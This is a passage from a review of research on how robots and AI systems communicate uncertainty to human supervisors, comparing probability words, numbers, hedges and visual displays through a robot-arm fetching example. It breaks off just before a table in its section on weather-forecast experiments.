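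A safety engineer might reasonably say there is a "high risk" that the arm will touch somebody's hand when the chance is 2%. The supervisor could take "high risk" to mean that contact is almost as likely as not. Stopping the arm may still be the right decision at 2%, but she would be making it for the wrong reason, and after 20 such warnings with no contact she might no longer believe the robot.

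### "Possible" and "doubtful"

Two phrases can stand for the same probability and still lead people to different decisions. "Possible", "likely" and "a chance" draw attention to the event happening, while "doubtful", "uncertain" and "not quite certain" draw attention to it not happening. Teigen calls this difference directionality. A simple test is to ask people to complete a sentence containing the phrase. They tend to complete "It is possible that this is the right box, because..." with a reason in favour, such as the box being blue, and "It is doubtful that this is the right box, because..." with a reason against, such as there being another blue box beside it.

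Teigen and a colleague, Brun, showed how much this can matter by describing a patient called Marianne, who was considering a new treatment for migraine. When they told participants there was "some possibility" that the treatment would help, nearly all said they would advise her to try it. When they said it was "quite uncertain" that it would help, only a third did. People took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30 to 35%. Of the participants who received only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

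Probability phrases can suggest what to do as well as how likely something is, which can be either a fault or a useful tool in a robot. A robot arm that estimates a 0.35 probability that it has the right box could say "There's some chance that this is the right one" or "It's doubtful that this is the right one." Both are accurate, but the second is more likely to make the supervisor stop the arm. A designer might choose it for that reason if picking the wrong box is expensive. The designer would then be making part of the supervisor's decision, and would need to know how much a wrong box and an unnecessary check cost.

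However, people agree less about what negative phrases mean. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which people's best estimates of what an author meant by "unlikely" had a standard deviation of 20.7 percentage points, compared with 13.0 for "likely". "Unlikely" may be better at making a supervisor hesitate, but it gives her a less precise idea of how much doubt there is.

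The direction of a phrase can also show whether an estimate has risen or fallen. Teigen describes research in which speakers typically called an outcome "probable" when its probability had risen from 30% to 60%, but "not certain" when it had fallen from 90% to 60%. A robot that always uses the same phrase for 60% does not convey this difference. A fall from 90% is probably worth reporting to a supervisor watching an arm approach a box, because new camera data must have counted against the robot's choice.

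Repeating a probability phrase also changes the chance people infer from it. When two financial analysts each call a gain "rather likely", people infer that it is "quite likely", but when both call it "not completely certain", people infer a lower chance than either analyst suggested. This can be sensible if the analysts have separate evidence. But a robot arm that says "probably" when it chooses a box and again when it grips it may be relying on the same camera image both times, in which case the supervisor has no reason to become more confident.

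### Whether a published scale helps

Kent's idea eventually caught on elsewhere. Several organisations now publish scales that assign a range of probabilities to each phrase, but the scales disagree.

| Scale | Range for "likely" or "probable" |
|---|---|
| Kent | 63–87% |
| US intelligence standard (ICD 203) | 55–80% |
| NATO | 60–90% |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 66–100% |

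An estimate of 0.70 is "likely" or "probable" on all five scales. An estimate of 0.62 is "likely" on the NATO and American intelligence scales, but "about as likely as not" on those of the food authority and the IPCC. On Kent's scale, it falls into a small gap between "chances about even" and "probable".

Wintle and colleagues tested whether a scale helps the reader. They showed 924 people eight statements from American intelligence reports, each with one of four phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One group saw only the words. A second could click on a link to the official table, and a third could hold the mouse over the phrase to see its range. A fourth saw the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Everyone then gave the lowest, best and highest figures they thought the writers had in mind.

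The researchers compared each person's range with the official one by dividing the width of the overlap by the total width the two ranges covered. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%. If someone gave 1–15%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered, an overlap of 53%.

| What people saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
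|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the mouse-over had little effect, partly because fewer than half of the people who had them ever used them. But even among people who opened the table at least once, the overlap was only 44%. Wintle and colleagues also cite an earlier study of IPCC statements in which people consulted the table only one time in eight, and another in which weather forecasters trained on set meanings varied as much as anyone else when the context changed.

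Even when participants saw the official range in brackets, almost a fifth of their best estimates fell outside it. Some may have doubted that the authors meant the ranges literally. People who were better with numbers agreed more closely with the scale, although the correlation was moderate (0.25).

A list of phrase meanings in the robot's manual or on the control-room wall is therefore unlikely to help much. The supervisor would have to look away from the arm to read it, which takes much more effort than clicking a link in an online survey.

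### Probability words about autonomous vehicles

In *Expressing uncertainty in Human-Robot interaction*, Bartneck and Moltchanova (2020) examined which percentages people associate with phrases such as "likely" and "almost certainly not" in the context of autonomous vehicle use. They were concerned that robotics researchers have to explain risks to participants, journalists and policy makers, most of whom struggle with probability. Earlier work had shown that people don't always understand the numbers they are given, so Bartneck and Moltchanova investigated whether words could convey the risks instead.

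People had a preferred order for the phrases, but they matched phrases to percentages less consistently than the researchers had hoped, and the researchers advise using numbers alongside the words. They intended the phrases for researchers talking about robots. A passenger might react differently to a car that said "This is probably the right turning" while slowing down.

If a supervisor only has time to check some of the fetches, it is enough to know how the probability words rank. She can check the boxes that "may be" right before the ones that are "probably" right, whatever percentages she attaches to those words. But to decide whether a particular fetch is worth checking at all, she needs to know what probability the word stands for.

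Suppose again that a check takes one minute and a wrong box wastes five. If the chance that the box is right is *p*, letting the arm continue wastes 5(1 − *p*) minutes on average, so a check is worthwhile only when *p* is below 0.80. The arm estimates *p* at 0.70 and says "This is probably the one you want." The supervisor should check, because continuing would waste a minute and a half on average.

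Participants in a study by Wintle and colleagues gave an average best estimate of 73% for "likely", which Kent and Wark both treat as equivalent to "probably". That is very close to the arm's 70%, but the standard deviation was 13 points. If supervisors interpret the word as these participants did, and the answers roughly follow a bell curve, about three in ten would take it to mean more than 80% and wrongly let the arm continue. A supervisor who took it to mean 85% would expect to lose 45 seconds by not checking, half the true average loss.

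Having three boxes to choose from causes another difficulty. Teigen points out that the standard scales seem to assume only two outcomes, so that an even chance means 50%, whereas in a raffle with many tickets everyone has an equal chance and nobody's is close to 50%. Suppose the arm gave its boxes probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The first box would be the best choice but more likely wrong than right, so "probably" would be false. "It's unlikely that this is the one" would be true, but the supervisor might conclude that the arm should take a different box, which would be a worse choice. No single probability word avoids both mistakes, but the arm could avoid them by saying "This is my best guess, but it's more likely to be one of the other two."

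### When a language model chooses the word

If a language model writes the robot's sentences, the model turns a numerical estimate into a word, and the supervisor turns the word back into a number. The evidence on whether models and people match the same words to the same numbers comes from tests of language models without robots.

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions. They compared the answers with the averages from the 20 human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and gave almost the same numbers as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They generally gave the other expressions higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

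This matters when the word describes a fault. If a model says "It's unlikely that I have the wrong box", "unlikely" may stand for a higher chance of error than the supervisor takes it to mean, and she will be too relaxed. Petridis and colleagues give a similar warning about safety systems that describe a fault as "improbable". They found some sign that the models' figures were inflated by about two points more for negative words than for positive ones, but the result was borderline.

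The models also came closer than people do to treating "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites, whose probabilities would add up to 100%. The average figures for the two words add up to 85% in the human studies and about 96% for the models. Designers therefore can't assume that supervisors will treat "unlikely to be wrong" and "likely to be right" as interchangeable.

In a further test, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a word that fitted it, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original on average. Four smaller models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3 8B, missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. This should worry anyone who plans to let a small model on the robot's own computer choose the probability words.

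Context can affect how language models interpret probability words even more than it affects people. According to Petridis and colleagues, *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that a model assigns a higher probability to the same expression when it already believes the statement, and that this effect was much larger in models than in people. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human estimates for some English expressions but not others, and that the match changed when the prompt involved gendered roles or a Chinese context. A language model that summarises messages from several robots for the supervisor could therefore change the level of certainty that a robot expressed with "probably".

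In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how often models are right when they use a probability word, rather than what models say the word means. They combined earlier surveys into a table of 115 expressions, each with a value based on an average of 336 human ratings. They then asked models to include such expressions in their answers to test questions and used the table to convert the words into confidence scores. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where the scores did worse than chance.

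Duan and colleagues then replaced the human values with values fitted to each model. Their method, VOCAL, adjusts the value of each expression until the values predict as well as possible which answers are right. An answer with several expressions gets the average of their values. The value of a rare expression also depends on the values of expressions with similar meanings, so that two or three lucky answers don't give "faint chance" a high value. The fitted values clearly outperformed other methods that need only one answer from the model, and did about as well as methods that need many.

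A program can use such a table directly, but a supervisor will still give the words their ordinary meanings. The designer would have to recalibrate the phrases before the arm speaks, as with numerical estimates, and would need a record of when the robot succeeded and failed after using each phrase.

### What numbers add

A number removes one source of confusion, since listeners don't have to guess which figure the speaker had in mind. Teigen describes a "communication preference paradox", in which people prefer to speak in words but to hear numbers. The preference for numbers is weaker when the probability is poorly known.

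Numbers also make a speaker sound more expert, which may explain the results of a small robot experiment. In *Expressions of robot confidence and their effect on trust and acceptance* (2021), 26 people played a shell game, trying to work out where an object was hidden, while a humanoid robot called Milo recommended an answer. Milo sometimes gave its confidence as a number ("I am 95% confident") and sometimes in words ("I am very confident"). The researchers also varied its facial expressions. They found very strong evidence that the robot's confidence affected whether players took its advice, and players were more likely to trust it when it used numbers.

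With only 26 players, the size of the effect is uncertain. Its cause is also unclear. Many people may take "very confident" to mean less than 95%, in which case the players were responding to a higher level of confidence and not to the numerical format. A fair comparison would first find out what percentage each player associates with "very confident" and then use that number.

More seriously, players trusted the robot whether or not its advice improved their performance. Such trust can't help anyone tell good advice from bad. If the estimate behind the number is poor, a more persuasive format makes things worse. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found that simple confidence scores for a real robot arm were no better than chance at telling success from failure. Announcing such a score as "73%" would make it seem more reliable than it is.

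The main argument for probability words is that they are easy to say and understand, and don't imply more precision than the speaker has. Teigen cites Budescu and Wallsten's principle that the precision of a statement should match how predictable the outcome is. A robot can follow this principle and still use numbers, by saying "about 70%" or "60 to 80%" when its test results don't support a more precise figure.

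Numbers are also less neutral and less clear than they look. When Teigen and Brun asked people to complete sentences such as "The team has a 30% chance of success, because...", they gave reasons for success about half the time. A supervisor who hears "30%" therefore learns the amount but not how to act on it. In a study of investment forecasts, people rated "unlikely" as clearer than a 25% chance. Grammar also matters. People who said "I am 70% certain" that someone would win a race also said that "it is 60% certain", so a robot that switches between the two forms may seem to have changed its estimate.

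A robot can state its confidence in the current fetch ("I am 70% confident") or its record on similar fetches, which somebody can check ("I was right on 7 of the last 10 fetches like this one"). *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) compared these confidence and frequency formats for software predictions, with no robot involved. Whether users accepted a prediction depended mainly on how confident the model was. Users rated explanations that included uncertainty as better in several respects, and they rated the frequency format above the confidence format. These ratings don't establish that frequencies lead to better decisions.

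The frequency format does have one advantage over a percentage, in that it can show how much evidence there is. "70% confident" could describe either 7 successes in 10 attempts or 700 in 1,000. By a standard 95% interval, the first result is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 40% to 89%, and the second with a rate of 67% to 73%.

The format's weakness is the phrase "like this one". The arm's record may come from well-lit shelves with one blue box on each, while the supervisor is looking at a dim bench with two. A designer can also make the record look better or worse by choosing which past fetches count as similar. For example, the arm that states 90% and 40% has been right 70 times in 100 over all its fetches, but when it is unsure, the supervisor needs its record on doubtful fetches, where it has been right 16 times in 40.

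### Saying both

Bartneck and Moltchanova's advice to combine words and numbers has good support from written reports. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, adding numerical ranges in brackets doubled the overlap between readers' interpretations and the intended meaning. The number specifies the probability, and the word helps the listener see quickly whether it is high or low and which way her judgement should lean.

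Pairing a probability word with a number works only if the two agree. "Probably this one, about 70%" uses the word as most people understand it, but if a robot says "Almost certainly this one, about 70%", the supervisor has to decide whether to believe the word or the number. Designers can avoid this by basing each phrase's range on a survey of what listeners think it means, instead of inventing ranges and hoping that people will learn them.

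People who dislike numbers may get used to them. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added scores out of ten to its probability phrases from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". At first the analysts resisted using numbers, especially percentages, because they worried that readers would take the figures for scientific calculations. By the unit's own account, they got used to the scores and paid more attention to the judgements behind them.

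A reader can reread text in brackets, but a supervisor hears a robot's sentence once, possibly while another robot is talking. In focus groups for the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people generally found concise statements easier to understand than complicated ones. "Probably this one, about 70%" is short enough to say before the arm reaches the box. "Likely, meaning between 55 and 80%" is closer to what Wintle and colleagues tested, but it takes longer to say and gives the supervisor two figures to remember. Their participants also read at their own pace and didn't have to decide whether to stop a robot arm.

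## When a hedge is heard as doubt, politeness or weakness

A supervisor who knows what probability "I think" usually stands for can still misread it, because the speaker may not mean a probability. "I think this is the blue box" may express a low estimate, while "I think you should move your hand" may only soften an order, and "I think it's safe, but check for yourself" may protect the speaker from blame. The third premise of the argument for speaking up, that the listener recovers the estimate from the wording, therefore depends on her working out what the hedge is for.

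People learn to interpret hedges by listening to other people. Ulmer and colleagues summarise research in which speakers hedged more when they talked to someone of higher status, such as a manager, and when the consequences were serious. Hedging also helps speakers keep their credibility, because a firm claim attracts more scrutiny if it proves wrong. Supervisors are therefore likely to hear polite hedges from human subordinates, which gives them a reason to discount the same words from a robot.

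### The same words at 99% and at 55%

A robot arm might say "I think this is the blue box" when it estimates a 0.99 probability that it is right. If the supervisor hears "I think" as doubt, the sentence misleads her, because few listeners would take the phrase to mean near certainty. If she hears it as politeness, it does no harm. At a probability of 0.55, "I think" is a fair report of the arm's doubt, but a supervisor who hears it as politeness may let the arm continue when it is almost as likely to be wrong as right.

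As before, a check takes one minute and a wrong box wastes five. Letting the arm continue therefore wastes an average of three seconds when the probability that it has the right box is 0.99, and two and a quarter minutes when it is 0.55. The supervisor should ignore the first hedge and act on the second, but she can't tell them apart. If the two kinds of fetch are equally common, her best option is to check every fetch, which takes one minute each time. If the arm said "I think" only for the doubtful fetches, she would lose an average of about 32 seconds per fetch.

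A designer can find out why a robot hedges by changing one thing at a time. If "I think" comes and goes as the robot's estimate changes, with the same listener and the same stakes, it expresses doubt. If it stays whatever the estimate is, but disappears when the robot writes to a log instead of speaking to a person, it expresses politeness. A hedge on every action that could lead to a complaint is probably there to protect the manufacturer, which has a reputation to lose and could point to the repeated "please check" in the log after an accident.

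A robot that hedges more when the stakes are higher is not necessarily protecting itself, however. It might warn of a 2% chance that it will touch somebody's hand and stay silent about a 2% chance that it has the wrong box. A cautious employee might do the same to avoid blame, but so would a robot that correctly judged an injury to be far worse than a wasted trip. The warning becomes suspect if the robot gives the same one at 2% and at 0.001%.

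### Advice from a robot helper

The best-known experiment on hedging robots is about politeness. In *How a robot should give advice*, Torrey, Fussell and Kiesler (2013) wanted to make a robot's advice sound less like a command. They showed people videos of human and robot helpers who used hedges such as "kind of", discourse markers (small words such as "now" that organise speech), both, or neither. Viewers found human and robot helpers more considerate, more likeable and less controlling when they used hedges or discourse markers. Combining the two worked no better than using one.

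The hedges in these videos softened advice and did not report doubt, so we can't tell from the ratings whether hedging would help anyone catch a mistake. The ratings do suggest a conflict, because a robot that says "I think" to be polite makes its real doubts harder to notice. Discourse markers worked without hedges and don't express probability, so a designer could use them for politeness and keep "I think" for fetches where the arm is unsure.

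Strait, Canning and Scheutz, in *Let Me Tell You!*, repeated part of the experiment to see whether the result held for people who dealt with the robot themselves. The study had 45 participants and used simple drawing tasks with two robots, one more human-like than the other. A third of the participants watched videos of an actor following the robot's instructions, as in the original study. Another third did the drawing themselves with the robot in the room, and the rest did it with the robot at a distance. Everyone heard both direct and indirect instructions.

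Participants overall found the robots more likeable and less controlling when they spoke indirectly, but only those who watched videos found indirect speech more considerate. Twelve of those 15 viewers preferred it. In each of the two groups that did the drawing, nine out of 15 preferred direct speech, close to an even split. A polite style that appeals to an onlooker may therefore have little appeal for the person who has to follow the instruction.

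The study is a weak test of hedges, though, because "indirect" speech could include praise, reasons and other forms of politeness. In Strait and colleagues' example, the direct version is an instruction to sketch an oval for a koala's nose. The indirect version adds "Great!", "Now" and "let's", but no hedge.

Soft wording can also be inappropriate when a robot refuses a request. In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) found that people judged polite wording more effective and more appropriate when it was direct and formal than when it was indirect and informal. A robot refusing an unsafe order should probably not open with "I'm not sure I should really do that", which invites the supervisor to repeat the order.

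### Weak speakers and thoughtful ones

Psychologists who study human speech classify hedges as "powerless language". *Uncertainty can increase explanatory credibility* (Khemlani, Gartenberg and colleagues) cites several studies in which people rated statements containing "sort of", "kind of" or "probably" more negatively than similar statements without a hedge. These findings are compatible with the results on robot helpers, because a hedge can make the speaker more likeable and the statement less convincing.

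Khemlani and colleagues, however, found the opposite in their own experiments. In the first, 38 students read short puzzles to a humanoid robot through a tablet. In one puzzle, James strengthens his heart if he does regular aerobic exercise, but he did not strengthen his heart. The robot then offered an explanation, such as a heart defect from birth. It first made a confident remark, like "That's easy", to half of the students and an unsure one, like "Hmm, that's a tough one", to the other half, with a facial expression to match. The students accepted 75% of the unsure robot's explanations and 63% of the confident robot's.

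A second experiment, with 45 students, added deductions that follow logically from the puzzle, such as "James did not do regular exercises". The students again accepted more explanations from the unsure robot, but its manner made no clear difference to how many deductions they accepted. They accepted 87% of the deductions overall, which left little room for an increase.

Khemlani and colleagues suggest that listeners took the robot's uncertainty as a sign that it had thought harder and considered alternatives. But the experiments had no neutral robot, so the students may simply have rated a boastful one lower. The first result is also statistically weak, since the basic comparison was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction.

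If the effect is real, it is a problem for a supervisor. Picking out a blue box in poor light is more like explaining than deducing, because the evidence leaves several answers open. A robot arm that says "Hmm, that's a tough one" before it reaches might make her more willing to let it continue, though the hedge was meant to make her check. The students' greater agreement didn't show better judgement, since nothing in the puzzles showed whether James had a heart defect.

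Neither set of findings covers what happens after the speaker turns out to be wrong. According to the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility once listeners discover their errors, while speakers who hedged lose less trust. A supervisor who works with a robot for months will see many of its errors, so short experiments probably exaggerate the drawbacks of hedging. But a robot that performs poorly could also keep more trust than it deserves by hedging on everything.

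Some evidence favors moderate hedging, but it comes from a study that involved no robot. Xu, Song and Lee had a simulated language model help 156 people make decisions in Codenames, a word-guessing game. Its advice expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. In a summary of the project, they report that medium uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than the other two levels, whether or not the advice was accurate. The summary doesn't give the size of the differences.

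This result is hard to use because it held whether or not the advice was accurate. A designer who followed it literally would give the arm the same moderate hedge at 0.99 and at 0.55. People might enjoy working with such an arm, but they couldn't use its hedges to decide which fetches to check. Xu and colleagues recommend putting accuracy first, especially on difficult tasks.

### "I'm not sure" against "It's not clear"

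*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments to measure both what people did with hedges and what they thought of them. It tested a search assistant, not a robot. The researchers asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw an answer from a fictional search engine that ran on a language model. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers picked questions so that four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow the links in an answer or search the internet themselves.

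One group saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A computer chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges gave no information about which ones were wrong. The last group saw no answers from the system.

| What people saw | People | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly | Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
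|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 104 | 81% | 64% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges on half | 92 | 75% | 73% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 94 | 78% | 68% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No answers from the system | 114 | 58% | 74% | – | – |

With first-person hedges, people agreed with the system less, had less confidence in it, were less willing to use it and got more questions right. All four differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction on agreement, confidence and accuracy, but none of the differences from the group without hedges was significant. Neither kind of hedge changed how capable or honest people thought the system was. The group without the system got the most questions right, which is unsurprising because half of the system's answers were wrong.

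Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person wording has the stronger effect, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. When they compared the two kinds of hedge directly, the only significant difference was in willingness to use the system. Within each group, the impersonal hedge made a larger difference between responses to hedged and unhedged answers. Agreement fell from 85% on unhedged answers to 71% on those with an impersonal hedge, but only from 80% to 73% with a first-person hedge, which was not a significant drop.

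The first-person hedges may have worked partly as a general warning, so that hearing "I'm not sure" a few times made people more careful about everything. People in that group got 76% of the hedged questions right and 74% of the unhedged ones, compared with 64% for people who never saw a hedge. These figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough. The fourth premise requires the listener to check the doubtful actions and leave the others alone, so a general warning would not satisfy it.

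People did react to individual hedges as well. With first-person hedges, the share who reported doing their own internet search rose from 23% on unhedged answers to 34% on hedged ones. Kim and colleagues then looked separately at the questions that the system had got right and wrong:

| Hedge | Correct when the system was right | Correct when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First person: unhedged answers | 92% | 44% |
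| First person: hedged answers | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal: unhedged answers | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal: hedged answers | 83% | 48% |

Both kinds of hedge led some people to avoid wrong answers and others to reject right ones. The hedges helped overall because the system was wrong so often. If people reacted in the same way to a more accurate system, randomly placed first-person hedges would stop helping once the system was right about 74% of the time, and impersonal ones once it was right about 57% of the time. For a robot arm that gets 70% of fetches right, randomly placed first-person hedges would help very slightly and impersonal ones would do harm. Hedges should help more if they coincide with the arm's actual errors.

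The participants' explanations suggest a more useful difference between the two wordings. Asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of those who saw first-person hedges pointed to limits of the system, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. Those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question (52% against 41%). For a robot, these kinds of doubt have different remedies. A supervisor may check the camera feed if the robot says "I'm not sure which one is blue", but rephrase the instruction if it says "It's not clear which one you mean".

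### Less pleasant and more useful

People can also make good use of a system's doubt but like the system less for it. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, a 2026 experiment with 210 people, participants decided whether to accept an AI system's placements in a shared task. Hedged messages were among the best for decision quality but among the worst for how smooth the interaction felt. Generic messages felt smoothest, and people who received them accepted almost every placement.

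UC Irvine (2025) describes research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers in which people generally overestimated how accurate language models were. They judged a model's accuracy better when its wording reflected its uncertainty. Unlike the random hedges in the medical experiment, these phrases matched the model's confidence, so listeners benefited from taking them seriously.

A designer who chose a robot's wording by asking people which version they liked would probably remove the hedges. The drop in willingness to use the medical system was a fair reaction, because the system was wrong half the time. Whether the same reaction to a robot would be fair depends on how often the robot is wrong, which a satisfaction survey doesn't measure.

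### Who is "I"?

"I'm not sure" may mislead a supervisor even when the robot's estimate is good. People use the phrase to report a state of mind, but a robot's software may have only a set of probabilities. Someone who hears a robot talk like a colleague may also expect it to have a colleague's other abilities, such as noticing that an instruction makes no sense or remembering yesterday's mistake. Kim and colleagues list deception and excessive trust among the possible harms of human-like systems, and note that people can treat machines socially without being aware of it.

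The usual reply is that listeners take the phrase as information and don't draw conclusions about whether the system has a mind. The medical experiment supports this. Ratings of how human-like the system seemed were almost the same with first-person hedges (3.00 out of 5), impersonal hedges (3.13) and no hedges (3.07). Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 attributed them to the system's inability to answer that question, for example because it had found conflicting sources. A few described a mechanism, such as a certainty score that triggers a message when it falls below some level.

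Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, tested human-like language more broadly by showing 606 people a video of an emergency worker questioning a chatbot about an incident. Trust did not differ significantly between human-like and machine-like wording. However, the chatbot showed its uncertainty with a percentage or with colours, so the experiment did not test phrases such as "I'm not sure". The participants also only watched the conversation.

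Given these results, the objection that saying "I" makes people mistake the machine for a person looks weak for text on a screen, though it may hold for a moving robot with a voice. The ratings don't address a subtler objection, that listeners may know they are dealing with a machine and still interpret its words by rules they learned from people. If the students in the puzzle experiments took "Hmm, that's a tough one" as a sign of careful thought, they were applying a rule that can work for people. It failed here because Khemlani and colleagues had recorded every answer in advance. Some participants in the medical study similarly suspected the system of hedging for human reasons, such as to seem thoughtful, protect its credibility or avoid liability.

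Ulmer and colleagues accept that people interpret machines in this way but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a machine has to imitate human ways of expressing uncertainty to some degree if people are to find its statements intuitive and trustworthy. This is persuasive for hedges that report doubt, since people already know how to respond to them, but much less so for hedges that show deference or avoid blame. If a robot used those too, its supervisor would have to work out whether each hedge expressed doubt, as she does with people, but without years of acquaintance to help her.

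Dropping the "I" isn't a complete solution, because impersonal wording can suggest the wrong cause of the doubt. If the arm's camera is dirty, "It's not clear which box is blue" suggests that the boxes are hard to tell apart, when a person standing beside them could do it easily. "The camera can't separate blue from grey" avoids both the human-like "I" and the false suggestion, and the supervisor learns what to fix. Kim and colleagues did not test this kind of wording, and a robot can use it only if its software has identified the source of the doubt.

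## How visual displays compare with words

If the arm says "The camera can't separate blue from grey," the supervisor learns why it is unsure but not how likely each box is to be the right one. The arm could speak all three probabilities: "70% this one, 25% the one on the left, 5% the one at the back." But a supervisor who hears them once while doing other work may not remember them, and with ten boxes the arm would probably not finish the list before its gripper closed. A screen can show the three probabilities as bars, which the supervisor can read at a glance.

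### What a picture can hold

Visual displays have a larger advantage over words when the robot is unsure about a location. If a robot arm can't tell which box an order refers to, using words means describing the boxes, and the descriptions can be as ambiguous as the order. For example, "the one on the left" could mean the robot's left or the supervisor's. A bar drawn beside each box in the camera image can show how likely that box is to be the right one without describing it. A robot searching a building may have a probability for each of several thousand squares on its map, which are too many to say aloud but can be shown all at once on a shaded map.

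Displays also show change better than speech does. If the arm's estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.70 as it approaches a box, a line on a screen shows how far and how fast it fell and whether it has stopped. Speech gives the estimate only when the robot talks, and a robot that announced every change would talk constantly. The line also stays on the screen, so a supervisor who was looking elsewhere can still see what happened.

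None of this proves that people decide better with pictures.

### Submarines, radar contacts and shares

In one of the first tests, a military study titled *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making* (Kirschenbaum and Arruda, 1994), 16 experienced submarine officers estimated the position of another vessel in eight simulated scenarios. They saw the uncertainty either described in words or drawn as an ellipse around the area where the vessel might be. The ellipse led to better estimates of distance only when the ocean was noisy and the system had modelled the water conditions properly. The officers' confidence did not reliably differ between the two formats.

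*Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (Finger and Bisantz, 2002) compared pictures with numbers but did not test words. Participants had to decide whether contacts on a simulated radar screen were hostile or friendly. Some saw icons that became more degraded or blended as the contact's identity became less certain, some saw clear icons with a probability beside each, and some saw degraded icons with probabilities. People who saw only the degraded icons did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest. Adding numbers to the degraded icons therefore did not help, although adding numbers to probability words clearly helped readers in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues. A degraded icon may already be precise enough for a choice between two answers.

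*Displaying Uncertainty* (Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch, 2005) compared words, numbers and pictures in one experiment. Participants bought simulated shares whose uncertain profitability was shown with blurred and coloured icons, phrases, numbers or combinations of these. Format made little difference to performance, but participants did better with greater specificity, meaning a finer division of the probability scale. In a further study, participants rated how well each blur, phrase or number matched different probabilities, and their ratings were very similar across formats.

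A designer gains little by showing a single probability as a picture instead of a sentence if both are equally fine-grained. A bar that can be any height will probably work better than a choice of three phrases, but so would a sentence that gives a number, such as "about 70%".

Visual displays help more when the problem is spatial. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2013), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, argue that uncertainty should take the same form as the problem, which leaves the reader less to translate: a map for "where", a timeline or animation for "when", and numbers for a calculation. They cite an earlier study of ship arrival times in which an animated display helped under the hardest conditions but spatial and numerical ones did not.

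In one experiment, 15 submarine officers decided when they knew a vessel's position well enough to fire a torpedo. Each officer worked once with a table of possible positions, courses and speeds, and once with spatial displays. The chance of a hit was 80% with the spatial displays and 62% with the table. Officers who taught this skill did equally well with both, scoring 84% overall. The other officers scored only 54% overall but reached 75% with the spatial displays, not far below the instructors.

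The figures need some caution because the paper reports 27 hits and 10 misses, but 15 officers with two scenarios each would produce only 30 results. The spatial displays also contained more information than the table, because they graded every possible solution while the table listed only the most likely ones. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that a new supervisor would gain more than an experienced one from a picture of where the robot is unsure.

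By the same reasoning, a robot that is unsure which box to take should show this on the camera image. A map has no obvious place to show doubt about whether the gripper has a firm hold, and a short sentence may work just as well.

### Speech, text and pictures of the same forecast

Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *From Delays to Densities*, compared speech with pictures most directly, though their experiments concerned weather data and not a robot's own action. Participants ran an imaginary road-maintenance company for 12 nights with a budget of $12,000. Each night they received an uncertain forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salt cost $1,000, and ice on an unsalted road cost $3,000, so salting was cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was above a third. Participants earned a five-cent bonus for every $1,000 they had left.

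The choice has the same structure as deciding whether to check a fetch: pay a small, certain cost now or risk a larger one. The forecasts came in three forms, each with a plainer and a vaguer version:

- Text gave the most likely temperature, a range with a 50% chance of containing the true one, the full range, and whether warmer or cooler was more likely. The vaguer version added hedges such as "might be around".
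- Speech was a synthetic voice reading the same text. In the vaguer version it read the hedged text, paused before numbers, slowed down on numbers and hedges, and lowered its pitch slightly.
- The pictures were a plot of 20 dots, each standing for a 5% chance, and a smooth grey curve.

With the dot plot, the decision was almost a matter of counting. If seven or more dots lay at or below freezing (32°F), the chance of freezing was at least 35% and the road needed salt. Readers and listeners had to work out the chance themselves. For example, if the middle range began at exactly 32°F, the chance of a colder temperature was about 25%, which was too low to justify salting.

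The researchers calculated the forecast temperature at which people were equally likely to salt or not, and compared it with the ideal switching point. The table averages the versions of each format. Its percentages are approximate and based on the assumption that the forecasts followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree, which is close to the forecasts the researchers generated.

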